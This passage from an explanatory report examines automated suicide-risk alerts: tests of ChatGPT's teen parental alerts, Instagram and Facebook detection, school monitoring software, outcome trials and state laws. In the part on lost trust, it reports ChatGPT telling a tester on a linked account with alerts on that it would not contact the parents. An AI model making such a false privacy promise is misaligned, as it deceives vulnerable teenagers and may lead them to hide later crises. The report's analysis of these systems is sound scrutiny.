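| Delay | – | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

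The two later alerts did not give the time of the conversation that triggered them, so a parent could not have known whether the danger was minutes or hours old. They were not repeated when the testers kept discussing the same subjects. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. It rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent testing shows that its safety features work.

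OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how the alerts work, because accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. A representative told Tech Times UK that the company first checks the parent's identity, to avoid linking a child to the wrong adult (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The delay applies only once, when the accounts are linked, and OpenAI says it has committed to sending later alerts in under an hour. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less, and it stands by its interpretation.

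The reply weakens the test without fully explaining the result. The institute does not say how many of the new accounts had been linked for long enough. If only five had, a system that alerted parents in 45% of such conversations would still have sent no alerts about one time in 20. If all 13 had, the same would be true of a system that alerted parents in about 20% of them. Either rate would be poor for disclosures this explicit, but the test can't show that the true rate is near zero.

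Two of the four personas concerned eating disorders, and alerts for these became available only on September 10. At least one conversation on a linked free account took place a week later, but the institute does not give dates for all the conversations. Families were also unaware of the three-hour wait, because OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft.

### Does ChatGPT wait for a history of warning signs?

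The evidence that alerts depend on an account's history is weaker than the evidence that none arrived. The long-used accounts were also paid, had been linked for longer and had received a much wider range of prompts than the new ones, and any of these differences could have affected whether alerts were sent.

One date also casts doubt on the claim. The institute says the conversation that led to the later suicide alert took place on August 28, three days after its post-launch testing began. Unless testers had already been using that account, it had only a few days of sensitive history by then, rather than weeks.

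The institute worries most about a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then discloses a crisis for the first time. The worry is reasonable, but the institute's comparison didn't test this case, because its accounts had either no history or a lot of sensitive history. A better experiment would link many accounts for several days, use half for ordinary schoolwork and half for conversations about distress, and then enter the same disclosure on all of them.

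The 541 prompts came from one account, so two alerts don't mean that the system caught only two of 541 cases. A parent already told that a child may be suicidal doesn't need another alert for each later prompt, and a prompt can warrant a hotline number without warranting a call to a parent. Both of the long-used accounts eventually produced an alert. The more serious failure was the delay, which was three hours in one case and three days in the other.

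Part of that delay may have come before anyone at OpenAI saw the conversation. The institute measured the delay from the first disclosure, whereas a review target runs from the moment the software flags something. OpenAI could therefore review every flag within an hour and still alert a parent three days after the first disclosure. Even an hour may be too long for some crises, because elevated suicidal thoughts lasted one to three hours on average in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues. The institute reports that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures, though such apps have far fewer users to monitor.

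The two later alerts arrived faster than the two earlier ones, but four alerts are too few to show that the system got faster. The institute also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so it can't attribute differences between them to the teen version.

A tester following a scripted persona may disclose more, and more quickly, than a frightened 14-year-old, which should make detection easier. But human reviewers could have recognized some conversations as tests and sent no alert. Because every persona was in crisis, the alert test couldn't measure false alarms. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that some of its funding comes from makers of technologies it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

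### What ChatGPT told the testers

When no alert goes out, the chatbot's own reply is the remaining safeguard. The institute ran the same 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource before and after the launch:

| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
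| Involved a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

Between the two rounds, the share of ChatGPT's responses to prompts about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The share that gave any resource stayed at 88%, so about one in eight gave none in each round. For prompts about depression, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Clinicians still judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally did not help with self-harm.

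ChatGPT also included a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies to prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the experts had judged that none of the prompts warranted one. A company can't correct errors in both directions just by raising or lowering one cutoff for every subject.

Before the launch, nearly all the replies to these 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterward, only 13% contained one, so reviewers would also have had less information.

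No alert is possible for some teenagers because ChatGPT doesn't switch their accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from their behavior, but when the testers posed as young adolescents on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, none of the accounts switched. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts in a week and in some cases gave their age as 13, which ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies.

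### Instagram, Facebook and an early failure

Instagram's alerts use a simpler trigger. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced that Instagram would notify parents if their teenager repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. The company already blocks these searches and directs the user to helplines. Mediaweek's *Instagram to alert parents over repeated self-harm searches* (2026) quotes the threshold as a "few searches within a short period of time", and PhilSTAR Life reports that Meta consulted its suicide and self-harm advisers when setting it. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that only parents enrolled in Instagram's supervision program receive the alerts.

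Requiring several searches should filter out some idle curiosity and typing errors, but it misses a teenager who searches once, finds the results blocked and goes elsewhere. In the study by Moon and colleagues, about half of the young people who made such searches had stopped at least four weeks before their hospital admission, so an alert might reach the right family when nothing seems wrong. A teenager worried about a friend could also trigger an alert.

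Facebook's program is older than ChatGPT's and also relies on human reviewers. In 2017 the company began using software to find posts and live videos that might express suicidal thoughts. The software also used comments from other people, such as friends asking whether the writer was all right. Private chats lack such comments, although the comments help only people whose friends notice that something is wrong. Reviewers then decided whether to show the user sources of support or to contact emergency services.

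In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide over the preceding year. This count of responses doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, how many others the software missed or how many would have come to harm without a visit. Barnett and Torous (2019), in *Ethics, Transparency, and Public Health at the Intersection of Innovation and Facebook's Suicide Prevention Efforts*, called on the company to share enough information for outsiders to evaluate the program.

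A much smaller project had already shown that an alert can go to the wrong person. In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans released Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber when it found worrying phrases. The people whose tweets it scanned had not agreed to this and did not choose who received the emails. Critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when someone was vulnerable, and Samaritans suspended it within ten days. Trusted Contact avoids this problem by letting the user choose the recipient.

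### False alarms in schools

School monitoring is better documented publicly than the other systems, because American school districts have to release many of their records on request. Companies such as Gaggle scan students' school email and documents for signs of self-harm, violence, drug use and other problems, and send alerts to school staff.

In August 2025 the Associated Press published an analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. That implies a PPV of a little over one third, much higher than most of the projections for chatbots. But the alerts covered many subjects besides suicide, and the officials' judgments are a loose standard, since they could have classed a real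 problem as a non-issue if the student denied it. The records also leave out students whose distress the software missed, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity from them.

The same report describes Polk County, Florida, where nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations or hospital stays. In each case, officials or police considered a student dangerous enough to detain, partly because of the alert itself. These detentions don't show that the students would otherwise have attempted suicide, so they shouldn't be counted as confirmed successes.

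Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues (2023) looked for better evidence in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, a study by the research organization RAND. School staff told them about students whose risk they would not have noticed without the software. These accounts are credible, but the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software was or whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

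### What happens to people who get help

A reported rescue is weak evidence of benefit because most flagged people would have survived without an alert. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare people who received the response with similar people who did not. Few such comparisons involve behavioral traces, so the results below come mainly from health care.

The closest evidence comes from a trial on Koko, an online peer support service. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform*, studied users whose posts a classifier had identified as signs of a crisis. All received referrals to crisis services. Some, chosen at random, also received a short automated exercise in which they identified what might stop them from using a referral and got a response to that concern. Among those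 who answered a follow-up a few hours later, the exercise increased the use of crisis services by 23%.

The trial measured this benefit, and the exercise costs almost nothing to deliver. But fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, and the trial did not show whether using the services prevented suicide attempts. It also compared two ways of offering a referral, so it can't show how much the referral itself helped.

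Personal contact has helped some patients who were already in emergency care. In *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017) followed 1,376 patients with recent suicidal thoughts or behavior at eight American hospitals. The hospitals first provided their usual care, then added universal screening, and finally added safety planning and a series of phone calls after discharge. Over a year, 22.9% of patients in the first phase attempted suicide, compared with 21.5% in the second and 18.3% in the third. The drop with screening alone was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that identifying more people at risk does little unless they then receive further help. However, the hospitals introduced the phases one after another, so other changes over time could have contributed to the decline.

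Outreach was less successful among people who had not just sought emergency help. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training vs Usual Care on Self-harm* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of nearly 19,000 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Some were offered regular contact with a care manager, some were offered an online course in coping skills, and the rest received their usual care. Over 18 months, 3.27% of those offered a care manager, 3.92% of those offered the course, and 3.10% of those with usual care harmed themselves or died by suicide. Care management made no clear difference, and the rate in the group offered the course was significantly higher than with usual care.

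The trial tested low-intensity offers, which many patients did not take up, so it does not show that treatment fails. But it is directly relevant to alerts, because the patients were in a similar position to a user who receives an unexpected message. A well-meant response can have no benefit or even do harm, and stories from grateful patients would not have revealed this.

The US Veterans Health Administration has tested a system that covers both prediction and response. Its program uses medical records to identify the 0.1% of patients at highest predicted risk at each site and prompts clinicians to review their care. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide Risk Modeling Clinical Program* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that patients in the program attended more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts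 than comparable patients, but it found no difference in deaths. The study was not randomized. The clinicians also already had a relationship with the patients and could change their treatment, so they were in a much stronger position to help than a parent who receives a two-sentence email.

No trial has compared teenagers whose parents receive ChatGPT's alerts with similar teenagers whose parents don't. OpenAI could run a trial without withholding an alert in an emergency. For example, it could randomly vary the advice in the message or whether a counselor offers to call the parent, then ask families a few weeks later what happened.

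### When a response does harm

The harm depends largely on who responds. The police are usually the only service that can reach an unknown address within minutes, and a visit may save the life of someone who has already begun a suicide attempt. But in 2022 the Washington Post reported 178 cases over three years in which American police shot and killed a person they had been called to help. Such deaths are rare compared with the number of welfare checks, and most of the calls did not involve software. Still, an automatic system could increase the number of checks on people who were never in danger.

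Involuntary hospitalization can also do harm. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied people whom doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had evaluated for it. Some doctors approve hospitalization more often than others, and the doctor a person sees is largely a matter of chance, so the researchers could estimate its effect in borderline cases, where some doctors would hospitalize the person and others would not. In these cases, hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following three months. The finding is most relevant to the uncertain cases that a detector with many false alarms would add, and it doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would hospitalize.

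For teenagers, the more common risk is probably conflict at home. In the Common Sense Media test, one of the four personas was a girl whose mother had died and whose father was abusive, and she told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, as they did for the other personas. But an alert to her father might have made things worse, and a call from a counselor would have been safer. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so ChatGPT's alerts can't go to anyone else.

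An alert can also reveal something unrelated to a crisis. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed students, parents and teachers about school monitoring. Among LGBTQ+ students, 29% said that they or someone they knew had had their sexual orientation or gender identity revealed without consent because of the software. The share directly affected is smaller, since the figure includes students who only knew someone this had happened to. Among teachers, 44% said that police had contacted at least one student at their school because of something the software had flagged.

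There is little direct evidence on which groups the newer alerts flag too often or too rarely. As described earlier, depression markers failed among Black Facebook users, which suggests that a detector could miss distress in one group more than in another. In schools, poorer students may trigger more alerts even if they are at no greater risk, because a student who has only a school laptop does more private searching and writing under monitoring than a classmate with their own computer.

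Lost trust is harder to measure because it leads people to stop writing. In an earlier survey by the same group, about six in ten students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew they were being monitored. Some may only avoid swear words in school essays, but others may stop writing about distress.

ChatGPT may add to this problem by promising privacy it can't guarantee. The Youth AI Safety Institute recorded it telling a tester on a linked account with alerts switched on that it would not contact the user's parents. If a teenager confided in ChatGPT on that basis and a parent then received an alert, the teenager could reasonably feel deceived and might hide the next crisis from both the chatbot and the parent. Trusted Contact warns users in advance, which is more honest, even though some users will respond by saying less.

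OpenAI's announcements can also mislead parents. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who took the announcements at face value would expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble. A parent who believes this may assume that no alert means their child is fine, and ask fewer questions. This might be the easiest of the possible harms to reduce, since OpenAI could publish the share of crises its alerts are likely to miss, if it measured that share.

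### What California and New York require

Two US states require companion chatbots to respond when users express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies that operate AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must make "reasonable efforts" at detection, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law defines a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and remembers earlier conversations, so it is debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT qualifies.

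California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The two laws require only a referral, the response that depends least on an accurate detector. Neither requires a company to alert a parent, a friend or the police, so ChatGPT's parental alerts and Trusted Contact go beyond both laws.

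Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or PPV, or requires an independent test of the detector. California's comes closer, because it requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. But a count of referrals, which a company could double just by lowering its detector's cutoff, doesn't show how many referrals were appropriate or how many users in crisis received none.
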